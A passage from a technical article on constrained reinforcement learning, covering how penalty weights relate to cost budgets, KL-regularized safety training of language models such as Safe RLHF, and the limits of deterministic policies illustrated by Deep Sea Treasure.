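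If taking the shortcut in situation x has gain g(x) and positive cost c(x), the penalized robot takes it when g(x)/c(x) exceeds λ. Ties matter only if this ratio equals λ with positive probability. For λ to recover a budget in a one-step problem of this kind, the ratio must therefore have no atom at λ, whereas the theorems require that no single state have positive probability.

Problems with many steps have a similar test, which uses the best penalized value M(λ). Let π be any policy that maximizes R − λC. For any other weight λ′,

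M(λ′) ≥ R(π) − λ′C(π) = M(λ) − (λ′ − λ)C(π).

On a graph of M against the weight, the right-hand side is a straight line of slope −C(π) that touches the curve at λ and never rises above it. If the curve is smooth at λ, only one such line exists, so all the maximizers have the same cost and therefore the same reward, and λ recovers the budget equal to that cost. In the original shortcut problem, M(λ) = (1 − λ)²/2, which is smooth for every λ between 0 and 1. In the two-action problem, M(λ) is the larger of 1 − λ and 0, which has a kink at λ = 1.

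In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) reach a similar conclusion for programs that learn to make predictions under constraints, such as a limit on the false positive rate. Without convexity, the optimal weights determine only an average of the constraint values of several nearly optimal predictors, and no single predictor need match that average, so earlier methods returned randomized predictors. Rahimi and colleagues define a number that measures this mismatch and show that it is zero where the counterpart of M is smooth, so one deterministic predictor is enough there. They also assume that the predictors learned from data behave well as the amount of data grows.

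The same difficulty affects controllers for physical machines. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) look for deterministic policies because random actions are often unacceptable where safety matters. They consider the atomless assumption mild because random disturbances are common in physical systems. Under this assumption, they prove that there is no duality gap even if all policies must be deterministic, but they warn that recovering an optimal policy from the optimal weight "can be non-trivial". Their training method therefore adds small quadratic terms that discourage large actions and weights. Under a concavity assumption, the policy and the weight converge to a solution of this slightly altered problem.

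### A budget of zero

Even when the ratio of gain to cost has no atoms, a budget of zero may have no finite weight. The shortcut problem with gains between 0 and 1 has one, because any λ of 1 or more makes the robot refuse every shortcut.

The agent that chooses a number a between 0 and 1, with reward √a and cost a, has no such upper limit on the ratio. When λ is at least ½, its best choice under the penalty is a = 1/(4λ²), so multiplying the weight by 10 divides the cost by 100, but no finite weight brings the cost to zero. Each budget d above 0 and up to 1 has its own weight, 1/(2√d), which is the slope of the frontier √d and grows without limit as d approaches 0.

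A yes-or-no decision can fail in the same way, even with bounded rewards and costs. Suppose that the gain from the shortcut is always 1 and the cost x is uniform between 0 and 1. The penalized robot takes the shortcut when x is below 1/λ. For λ of at least 1, this gives

C = 1/(2λ²)

R = 1/λ.

With a budget of 0, the robot must refuse the shortcut with probability one and earn nothing. But at every finite weight, some shortcuts carry a small enough penalty to be worth taking.

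A budget close to zero requires a large but finite weight. A budget of 0.02 requires λ = 5, and a budget of 0.0002 requires λ = 50. For a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, the upper limit that Rozada and colleagues use for the weight is 1 divided by the budget that some policy leaves unspent. A robot that never takes the shortcut leaves the whole budget unspent, so the upper limits for the two budgets are 50 and 5,000, which are 10 and 100 times the weights needed. As the budget approaches zero, both the upper limit and the weight grow without bound.

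In a finite problem, any weight above the slope of the frontier's first piece recovers the smallest achievable budget, but that slope can be very large. Suppose the shortcut's gain is always 1 and its cost is equally likely to be 1/n, 2/n, and so on up to 1. The lowest-cost shortcut then has a gain-to-cost ratio of n, so the weight must exceed n to recover a budget of zero.

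## Language-model training that penalizes departure from a reference model

Continuously varying stakes can remove ties, and so can adding a strictly concave term to the objective. The usual method of training chatbots already includes such a term.

A language model gives a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x, so it is a policy whose actions are responses. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements as a numerical reward r(x, y), and the developer trains the language model to earn a high reward. The learned reward only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained on it alone can drift towards odd responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore also penalize departure from a *reference model*, usually the language model as it was before this stage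 of training. If a third model predicts harm as a cost c(x, y), the objective is

R(π) − λC(π) − βK(π),

where β is a positive number and K(π) is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the reference model π₀, averaged over prompts. For one prompt,

K(π) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], summed over all responses y.

The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π ever produces a response that π₀ never does.

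With this term, the constrained problem is to maximize R − βK among the policies with C ≤ d.

### Why there is only one maximizer

Take a single prompt and write s(y) = r(y) − λc(y) for the combined score of a response. The maximizer is

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the score:

s(y) = β ln[π_λ(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z.

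If we put this into the objective of any policy π, the terms containing π₀ cancel and leave

R − λC − βK = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_λ(y)].

The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π_λ, which is zero only if π = π_λ. Every other policy therefore has a lower objective value than π_λ, by exactly β times its divergence from π_λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof for the constrained case.

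Strict concavity also shows that the maximizer is unique. Reward and cost are linear in the probabilities and −βK is strictly concave, so if two different policies tied for the maximum, an even mixture of them would score higher than both, which is impossible.

The constrained problem is still concave, so if some policy costs strictly less than d, the constrained optimum maximizes the penalized objective at some weight λ. That objective has only one maximizer, so finding it solves the constrained problem.

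### The two-action problem with a reference policy

In the two-action problem, where only the risky action has a reward and a cost, both equal to 1, suppose that the reference policy takes each action half the time. The penalized maximizer takes the risk with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/β)).

Setting p = 0.3 gives λ = 1 + β ln(7/3), or about 1 + 0.847β. Such a weight exists for every budget above 0 and up to the cost of the policy that maximizes R − βK alone, which is more than ½.

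| β | Weight for a budget of 0.3 | Cost if the weight is 0.01 too low | Cost if the weight is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.847 | 0.302 | 0.298 |
| 0.1 | 1.085 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 1.008 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The right weight exists for every positive β, but the expected cost becomes more sensitive to the weight as β shrinks. Chittepu and colleagues show that, as λ rises, the expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β. (With many prompts, the variance is taken among responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts.) Here the variance at p = 0.3 is 0.21, so the rate is 2.1 for β = 0.1 and 21 for β = 0.01. The weights for different budgets also get closer to 1 as β shrinks. With β = 0.01, weights between 0.978 and 1.022 cover all budgets from 0.1 to 0.9.

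The KL term makes a budget of 0 harder to reach. Any weight above 1 recovered that budget without the term, but now p is positive at every finite weight, so the agent still takes the risk occasionally. Likewise, any response that the reference model can produce keeps a positive probability. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a language model required to give no unsafe responses may end up giving a few in exchange for a little more helpfulness. Under a KL penalty with a finite λ, the model is certain to give some unsafe responses unless the reference model never does.

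### A different problem from the original one

The unique maximizer solves the regularized problem, which can have a different solution from the original problem. This difference doesn't appear in the two-action problem, because a budget of 0.3 already determines p. It does appear for the robot with two shortcuts, whose best policy under a budget of 3.5 always took the storeroom and took the lobby half the time, for a reward of 7.5.

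Suppose the reference policy tosses a fair coin at each junction. With β = 1, a weight of about 0.984 recovers the regularized optimal policy, which takes the storeroom 98% of the time and the lobby 51% of the time. This policy has a cost of 3.5 and a reward of 7.43. With β = 3, the weight is about 0.556, and the robot takes the storeroom 84% of the time and the lobby 61% of the time, for a reward of 6.84.

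There is a simple limit on the loss. Let π* be the original constrained optimum and π_β the regularized one. Both are within budget, and π_β is the better of the two on the regularized objective, so

R(π*) − R(π_β) ≤ β[K(π*) − K(π_β)] ≤ βK(π*).

For the robot, K(π*) is ln 2, so the loss is at most 0.69β. For a language model, K(π*) can be much larger, because the highest-scoring response to a prompt may be one the reference model almost never gives. A response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ contributes a divergence of 46. The designer then needs a very small β to get close to the original optimum, and the result is most sensitive to the weight when β is small.

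Whether the difference counts as a loss depends on why the KL term is there. If it is there only to break ties, the designer wants β as small as possible. But developers of language models usually include it because they don't trust the reward model far from the reference, so the regularized problem is closer to what they want than the original.

### Regularizing every step

In a multi-step decision process, the designer can subtract β times the KL divergence of the agent's action probabilities from the reference policy's from the reward at each step, with the usual discount. If the reference policy is uniform over n actions, the divergence equals ln n minus the *entropy* of the agent's action probabilities, a measure of their randomness, so the penalty in effect rewards the agent for acting randomly.

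For a fixed λ, the best policy again has a closed form. In each state, the probability of an action is proportional to its reference probability times exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's immediate value r − λc plus the discounted best value of what follows, including later KL terms. This formula gives each action exactly one probability. The discounted KL total is also a convex function of the occupancy measure, so the mixing argument that showed the reward–cost frontier is concave still applies. The constrained problem with this KL term therefore has no duality gap if some policy's cost is strictly below the budget, and the right λ recovers the optimum.

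For the robot that had to divide its time between a base and two sites, every policy tied at the weights (1, 1), and no other weights had the optimum among their maximizers. Adding any positive reward for entropy breaks this tie. The robot has two permitted moves wherever it is, so the only memoryless maximizer at (1, 1) chooses between them with equal probability at every step. That policy spends a third of its time in each place, which was the optimum. It matches exactly only because the required shares happened to be those of the most random policy. With other required shares and a small β, the right weights differ from 1 by an amount proportional to β. Lu and colleagues' small reward for randomness relied on the same effect.

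A language model also works in steps, producing a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time. On average, the divergences at each token add up to the divergence for whole responses, so the formula for π_λ still holds. But using it to compute the next token's probability requires summing over every possible continuation. Chittepu and colleagues therefore claim an exact interpretation of λ only for methods that score complete responses, and call its use in token-by-token methods a heuristic.

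*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models a conversation as an infinite-horizon discounted CMDP, because a conversation may have no fixed end. It gives two algorithms that adjust the weight during training and learn from human comparisons without fitting a reward model. It proves that both converge to the optimum at polynomial rates.

### Safe RLHF

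In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought budgets into this kind of training. Their raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For a question about how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. Separating the judgments raised agreement among raters to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference.

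The cost model gives harmful responses a positive number and harmless ones a negative number. Dai and colleagues first set a limit of zero on the cost of every response, then replaced it with a limit on the expected cost because standard methods could not easily guarantee the stricter limit. They used a primal-dual algorithm.

"Safe RLHF" describes three rounds of training that started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of responses that raters flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the adjustable weight, because each round also used new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses.

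A comparison with fixed weights is more informative. Dai and colleagues trained models with λ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to measure how often each model's responses beat those of Alpaca-7B. The two smallest weights and the three largest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but improved the model less than the adjustable weight did.

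The theory does not predict this advantage. If training found the exact maximizer of an objective with a KL term, fixing λ at the right value would produce the same model that the adjustable method converges to. The advantage may arise because the right value lies between two of the tested ones, or because the way λ changes during training affects where an imperfect optimizer ends up. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

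### Finding the weight before training

The closed form removes most of the expense of searching for the right weight by repeated training. The best penalized value M(λ) is β ln Z averaged over prompts, so the upper bound on the constrained optimum is

M(λ) + λd = β · (average over prompts of ln E[exp((r − λc)/β)]) + λd,

where the expectation is over responses from the reference model. A designer can therefore collect responses from the reference model once, score them, and find the λ that minimizes this expression before any training.

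Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) built a method on this in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They prove that the optimal weight is unique if some policy is strictly inside the budget and the cost is not determined by the prompt alone. With several costs, the second condition becomes that no weighted combination of them is determined by the prompt alone.

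Huang and colleagues trained the model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which applies the closed form in reverse. If a model maximizes R − βK, the reward of a response must be β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses, so a developer can fit the language model directly to comparisons. They generated artificial comparisons from the combined score r − λc.

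In their main experiment, they took 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated a weight for each of eight safety requirements. Each requirement set how far the expected cost had to fall below the reference model's, from −1.4 (which allowed a small increase) to 5.4. They then trained one model with each weight. The measured improvements in safety were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly met their requirements.

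This is good evidence that a weight calculated in advance can produce the intended cost in a real language model, but it doesn't show the effect on actual harm, because the same cost model set the requirements and measured the results. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses instead, the method gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety among those compared, including a model that Dai and colleagues had trained with an adjustable weight. Dai and colleagues had found that an adjustable weight did better than fixed ones, but their method also uses a different training algorithm.

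### Budgets and weights in 2025 and 2026

Chittepu and colleagues apply the calculated weight without training the language model any further. The model writes 20 responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two models with about 3 billion parameters, after ordinary fine-tuning on instructions. To calculate λ, they used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. For Llama, they report the following results across a range of budgets. (Costs are negative because the cost model scores harmless responses below zero.)

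| Cost budget d | Calculated weight λ | Achieved cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The first budget does not bind, so the weight is zero. Near the lowest achievable cost, the weight rises sharply, as it did when the two-action budget approached 0. The limit between −4.5 and −5 is partly due to the number of responses, since a system that picks from 20 candidates can't return a safe response that is not among them.

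In the middle rows, the achieved cost is about 0.13 below the budget, whereas the exact theory predicts that the two are equal whenever λ is positive. Interpolating between the rows suggests that a weight of about 0.4 would have been enough to meet a budget of −4. Chittepu and colleagues treat this selection method as an exact case of their theory, but picking the best of 20 responses is not the same as drawing from π_λ, and the selection rule does not contain β. They suggest choosing a high estimate of λ in case real prompts differ from the calibration prompts, which would also push the cost below the budget.

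They then compared weights of 0, 0.6 and 2 for Llama, using separate reward and cost models as judges. A weight of 0 gave very harmful responses, and a weight of 2 gave up helpfulness for little extra safety. Safe RLHF, with its adjustable weight, had the best trade-off overall, though it could retrain the model while the fixed weights only selected among existing responses. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, the choice of weight hardly mattered. Chittepu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models), so it may have rated overall quality both times. That is plausible, but the benefit of the calculated weight still appears only with the kind of judge it was designed for.

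Other work adjusts the weight during training. DPO is hard to apply to r − λc because people have compared responses for helpfulness and for harm, but not for this combination. The method in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) first trains a model on the helpfulness comparisons and recovers the reward from its probabilities. It then trains a second model on the harm comparisons, with the recovered reward in the objective, and repeats this step as λ changes. This requires two models instead of the three in Safe RLHF.

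Du and colleagues compare their method with SACPO (*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, 2024), which needs the weight in advance. They report that their method does better than SACPO and about as well as a practical variant of SACPO that also uses a preset weight. Adjusting the weight therefore did not clearly improve on the best fixed-weight method in their comparison.

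Adjusting the weight brings back the oscillations that primal-dual methods have in smaller problems. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) reduces them with predictive updates to both the policy and the weights, the same idea as in ReLOAD.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed weight but applies it only to overspending. In the notation used here, it maximizes

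R(π) − βK(π) − w·max(0, C(π) − d).

Any weight w larger than the optimal multiplier λ* works. A policy that exceeds the budget then scores less than it would if the penalty were λ*(C − d), and under that penalty no policy scores above the constrained optimum. Every maximizer is therefore within budget and optimal. The argument does not need the KL term. In the original two-action problem, p = 0.3 is the only maximizer when w = 2.

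This objective, like the augmented Lagrangian, is not a fixed reward r − λc. The paper argues that ordinary Lagrangian methods guarantee safety and near-optimality only on average over many policies. That criticism is fair for unregularized problems, but the paper also uses the KL term. With that term, the right λ gives a single policy that is both safe and optimal, provided the model can represent every distribution over responses.

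### What a trained network can represent

A trained network cannot represent every distribution, so it may not be able to reproduce π_λ. Any policy's penalized value is below the maximum by β times its divergence from π_λ, so the best network for a given λ is the one with the smallest divergence. Its expected cost can still differ from the budget. If costs lie between −B and B and the network's average divergence from π_λ is k, a standard inequality limits the difference to B√(2k). A divergence of 0.02 can therefore shift the expected cost by up to 0.2B.

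The best weight for unrestricted distributions need not give the best trained model. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) bounds the resulting shortfall in terms of how well the network can approximate arbitrary distributions. It proposes training with one weight, measuring the trained model's cost, adjusting the weight and training again. This gives up the one-shot method's main advantage, which is needing only one training run.

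### Errors in the learned reward and cost

Errors in the scoring models distort even an unrestricted policy. In the two-action problem with β = 0.1, suppose the cost model scores the risky action at 0.9 instead of 1. With the weight of 1.085, which is right for the true cost, the agent then takes the risky action 56% of the time instead of 30%. With β = 0.01 and the matching weight of 1.008, the same scoring error makes the agent take the risky action almost every time.

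If the designer instead keeps the budget of 0.3 and recalculates the weight with the faulty model, the agent takes the risk one time in three, whatever the value of β, at a true cost of 0.33. The budget therefore limits the damage from this kind of error, which a fixed weight magnifies.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* gives the general formula, in which an error in the combined score multiplies a response's probability by exp(error/β) and by a normalizing factor that is the same for all responses to the prompt. If one response's score is 0.1 too high relative to another's, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when β = 0.1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.01. Errors in the reward, the cost and the weight all contribute to the combined error.

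The actual reward and cost models are far from perfect. In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs in the same order as the raters, and the reward models 76% to 78%. The cost models were more accurate at classifying single responses as safe or unsafe, with accuracies of 85% to 96%.

Huang and colleagues prove that if the learned models are accurate on average when comparing two responses from the reference model, their method's loss in the objective and its excess cost are at most proportional to the models' errors. But training moves the language model away from the responses on which this accuracy is measured. The theorem also assumes that the true optimum would meet the budget according to the learned cost model, and Du and colleagues point out that this is hard to verify.

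Calculating λ from a sample adds another error. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the right weight as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. But their bound contains a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β, so for small β it guarantees little unless the number of responses per prompt is very large. When β is small, π_λ concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives, and a small sample may contain none of them. A developer therefore has to measure the finished model's cost on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely its trained model is to meet the limit.

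## Policies that may not randomize

In finite problems, the reward–cost frontier is concave because a policy can randomize between other policies. If the designer forbids randomizing, the frontier can fall below its concave envelope, and at budgets where it does, no penalty weight gives even a value match. In atomless problems the frontier stays concave because a policy can use irrelevant details in place of a coin toss, but a problem with few states and deterministic transitions has no such details.

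### Reasons to forbid it

Szepesvári noted in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that random choices are harder to account for, reproduce and explain. Pseudorandom numbers would help only with reproducing them, since a program can generate the same numbers again. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and adds that deterministic policies help several agents coordinate.

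In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) write that real applications often require deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability. Their method keeps randomness during training so the agent can try different actions, then switches it off before deployment. They prove that this converges to the best deterministic policy in continuous control problems, under assumptions that prevent training from getting stuck at a poor policy.

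A designer may also forbid randomizing because the budget is meant to apply to each run, so exceeding it on some runs would be unacceptable even if other runs made up for it.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Peter Vamplew and colleagues devised a small test problem, Deep Sea Treasure, that shows how much a policy can lose when it may not randomize. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one cell at a time until it reaches one of ten treasures. The reward is the treasure's value, and each step has a cost of 1. Moves are deterministic. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) count only 60 cells that the submarine can occupy, and they prove that bumping into the sea floor or running out of time never helps.

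The only deterministic policies worth considering are therefore the shortest routes to the ten treasures. The table uses undiscounted totals and the original treasure values listed in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The third column gives the smallest bound from the penalized problem when the budget equals the number of steps.

| Steps | Treasure | Smallest penalized bound | Duality gap |
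|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 | 25.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| 13 | 24 | 83.0 | 59.0 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 | 39.8 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 | 36.3 |
| 19 | 124 | 124 | 0 |

With a penalty of λ per step, the nearest treasure scores 1 − λ and the farthest scores 124 − 19λ. The scores are equal when λ = 123/18, or about 6.83. The submarine goes to the farthest treasure below that weight and to the nearest above it. None of the other eight treasures is optimal at any weight.

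Suppose the budget is 14 steps. The best deterministic policy collects the treasure worth 50. The upper bound M(λ) + 14λ is 124 − 5λ for weights up to 6.83 and 1 + 13λ for larger ones, so its minimum, at the critical weight of 6.83, is about 89.8. This is 39.8 more than the policy collects. The policy falls short of the maximizers by the same amount at the critical weight, where it scores −45.7 and they score −5.8. Value match, containment and recovery all fail.

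With a budget of 2 steps, the submarine's best policy is to take the nearest treasure in one step, and any λ above 6.83 recovers that policy. The values do not match, however, because the smallest bound is 7.8 and the reward is 1. This case is the exception to the usual ordering of the three senses of reproduction. Among whole-number budgets from 1 to 19, a fixed weight recovers the best policy only for budgets of 1, 2 and 19.

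Experimental results match the arithmetic. In a test reported in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learner tried 11 weights and found only the nearest and farthest treasures. More weights would not have helped. The same study ran Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of good outcomes instead of a single score, and reports that it found every solution except one, which had a discounted reward of 6.78 and a discounted cost of 7.46.

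Those figures match the treasure worth 24 with a discount factor of 0.9. At that discount, the treasure worth 16 has a higher reward (6.89) and a lower cost (6.13), so the algorithm correctly left out the treasure worth 24.

### Points below the envelope

The *concave envelope* of the points on the reward–cost plot is the lowest concave curve with no point above it. Maximizing a weighted sum can find only points on this envelope. In Deep Sea Treasure, the envelope is a straight line from the nearest treasure to the farthest, and the other eight treasures lie below it. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise counts only two policies that are optimal for some weighted sum.

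Indraneel Das and John Dennis described this limitation for engineering design problems in 1997. They also pointed out that evenly spaced weights can produce badly spaced solutions even when the frontier has no dips. For reinforcement learning, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) credits the result to a 2008 paper by Vamplew and colleagues. (Papers on Deep Sea Treasure often call its front "concave", meaning that it dips. In the terms used here, such a frontier is *not* concave.)

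The dip depends on the treasure values. A weight would select the 14-step treasure only if that treasure's value rose from 50 to more than 89.8. At a value of 90, weights between 6.80 and 6.85 would select it, a range so narrow that a designer could easily miss it. *Dynamic Weights* uses a redesigned map, with a discount factor of 0.95, in which each treasure is the best choice for about 10% of the weights. MO-Gymnasium's *Available environments*, a catalogue of standard test problems, lists a default version with newer treasure values and a separate "concave" version with the original ones. A claim that a method solves Deep Sea Treasure with weighted sums therefore means little unless it names the version.

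A designer can sometimes remove a dip by measuring the reward differently. Suppose the submarine receives the natural logarithm of the treasure's value. With a weight of 0.2, the 14-step treasure now scores 3.91 − 2.8 = 1.11, the farthest scores 1.02, and all the others score less than 1, so a fixed weight recovers the best deterministic policy for a budget of 14. The change doesn't affect which deterministic policy is best under the budget, because a larger treasure always has a larger logarithm. If outcomes were random, the policy with the highest average logarithm might not have the highest average treasure. Taking logarithms also doesn't remove every dip, since the treasure worth 74 still lies below the envelope.

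### An average, or a limit on every run

A submarine that may choose its target at random at the start can reach the bound of 89.8. It heads for the farthest treasure with probability 13/18, about 72%, and otherwise for the nearest. It averages 14 steps, but each run takes either 19 steps to the farthest treasure or 1 to the nearest.

Whether 50 or 89.8 is the right answer depends on what the limit is for. Suppose a company pays for the submarine by the hour and sends it out hundreds of times. Only the total time matters, so collecting the 14-step treasure on every run gives up 44% of the achievable reward. The company can do better without randomizing if it sends the submarine to the farthest treasure on 72 of every 100 runs and to the nearest on the other 28. This takes 1,396 steps and collects 8,956 units of treasure, compared with 5,000 from the 14-step treasure. The schedule is predictable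 and easy to audit, but the policy must know the number of the run.

Now suppose the submarine carries enough air for 14 steps. The mixture would kill the crew on most runs, so 50 is clearly the right answer. The designer's mistake here was to write the limit as an expected cost. Forbidding randomization happens to correct it, because a deterministic policy in a predictable environment has the same cost on every run.

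Ruling out randomization would not correct the mistake in an unpredictable environment. If a current made a route take 10 steps nine times out of ten and 50 steps otherwise, a deterministic policy that always followed that route would average 14 steps, but the submarine would still run out of air on a tenth of its runs.

A designer who cares about the cost of each run should therefore apply the constraint to individual runs. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires a run's total discounted cost to stay within d with probability at least 1 − δ. For the submarine, with undiscounted steps and d = 14, the best treasure value is 50 when δ is 0. When δ is 0.1, randomizing helps again, because the submarine can go to the farthest treasure on a tenth of its runs and raise its average to 57.4.

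Cassimon and colleagues describe the same choice for multi-objective problems in general. Someone who runs one search to design a neural network cares about that single result, while someone who controls traffic lights cares about the average over many runs.

A penalty can also produce the right policy for the submarine with limited air. This penalty subtracts 15 for each step after the fourteenth. The farthest treasure then scores 124 − 75 = 49 and the 17-step treasure scores 29, so the 14-step treasure is the only maximizer, even among policies that randomize. Unlike a fixed multiple of cost, this penalty depends on the budget and requires the step count to be part of the state.

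The penalty weight on cost above the budget has to exceed 14.8, more than twice the critical weight of 6.83. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also penalized only cost above the budget. Any weight above the optimal multiplier was enough there, but that argument assumed no duality gap. With a gap, the penalty must also exceed the extra reward that policies over the budget can earn.

### Scores that are not weighted sums

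Researchers who want to find all ten treasures often use a non-linear score. The *Chebyshev* score measures how far an outcome falls short of an ideal one and counts only the worst shortfall. If the ideal is a treasure of 124 in a single step, the agent minimizes

max(124 − treasure, w · (steps − 1)),

where w is the weight on time. With w = 5, the 14-step treasure has a score of 74, the 17-step treasure 80 and the farthest 90, while all the others have scores of at least 100. Any w between about 4.63 and 7.69 selects the 14-step treasure, and every other treasure has its own range.

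The disadvantage is that a run's score is no longer a sum of per-step rewards. Standard reinforcement-learning methods choose the best action from the current state alone, which is valid only for sums. *Thresholded lexicographic ordering*, which *gTLO* (2022) generalizes, has the same problem. In this approach, the agent first tries to meet a threshold on one objective and then maximizes another. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* discusses a submarine with a limit of 16 steps.

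At the start, the farthest treasure is 19 steps away, so the submarine sets out for the one worth 50. Its first three steps also bring it closer to the farthest treasure, which is then only 16 steps away. If the submarine counts only the remaining steps, it now switches to the farthest treasure and takes 19 steps in total.

The remedy is to give the agent a record of the run so far. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) applies a Chebyshev score to the original treasure values and adds the reward already collected to the neural network's inputs. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) instead trains a network that takes the desired outcome as an input. The network found all ten treasures, while one comparison method found only the two extremes.

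According to *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, keeping such a record solves the problem only in deterministic environments. In a random environment, the expected cost also depends on runs that turn out differently. A submarine that has used 10 steps can't tell from its own record whether other runs have used 5 or 20.

With a non-linear score, the designer must also choose whether to score the average outcome or to score each run and then average the scores. A weighted sum gives the same result either way, but the Chebyshev score may not. With w = 5, the coin toss that averages 14 steps gets 65 by the first method and 99 by the second. The 14-step treasure gets 74, and lower scores are better, so the coin toss beats it only when the designer scores the average outcome.

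### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

The submarine has only ten routes, but in general the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Eugene Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, published in 2000, that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always solve this problem in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), a large class of famously difficult problems could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

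One of those problems is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a traveller using one-way roads can visit every town exactly once and return to the start. Szepesvári's short proof turns this question into a constrained decision problem. Each town is a state, and each road out of it is an action. The traveller receives a reward of 1 each time they leave the starting town and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of ½.

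A deterministic policy without memory always takes the same road out of a given town. If it brings the traveller back to the start after m steps, it does so every m steps, and the total reward is

1 + (½)ᵐ + (½)²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − (½)ᵐ).

If the traveller never returns, the total is 1. With four towns, returning every two steps gives 4/3, every three steps 8/7, and every four steps 16/15. The traveller can't pass through another town twice before returning, because the policy would then repeat that loop forever. A total of 16/15 therefore requires a tour of all four towns. If one constraint requires a total of at least 16/15 and another requires at most 16/15, a deterministic policy can meet both if and only if a tour exists.

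Allowing policies to randomize removes the difficulty. A traveller who follows a three-town loop with probability 7/15 and otherwise never returns also averages 16/15, even if no tour of the four towns exists. Linear programming can find such policies quickly, but their existence does not show whether there is a tour. The proof would also fail if policies could use memory, since the traveller could then visit one town twice, skip another and still return after four steps.

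A deterministic policy that meets a single budget is easy to find, because minimizing cost is an ordinary decision problem. Finding the best such policy is still hard, whether or not policies can use memory. Suppose the delivery robot passes a hundred junctions, each with a shortcut that has its own reward and cost. Choosing the best set of shortcuts within a budget is the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard.

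A penalty makes the robot's problem easy because the robot can decide each junction separately by comparing the shortcut's reward-to-cost ratio with λ. If no two ratios are equal, the designer can lower λ until one more shortcut would exceed the budget. The resulting policy falls short of the best policy within the budget by less than that shortcut's reward. A fixed weight is therefore nearly optimal for many small, separate decisions, even without randomizing. Deep Sea Treasure has such a large gap because it is essentially one large decision.

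For any deterministic policy, some reward makes it optimal, but finding a suitable reward for a given budget is hard. Ordinary decision problems can be solved quickly, so a method that always computed such a reward quickly would also give a fast solution to the NP-hard problem.

### Approximation in 2024 and 2025

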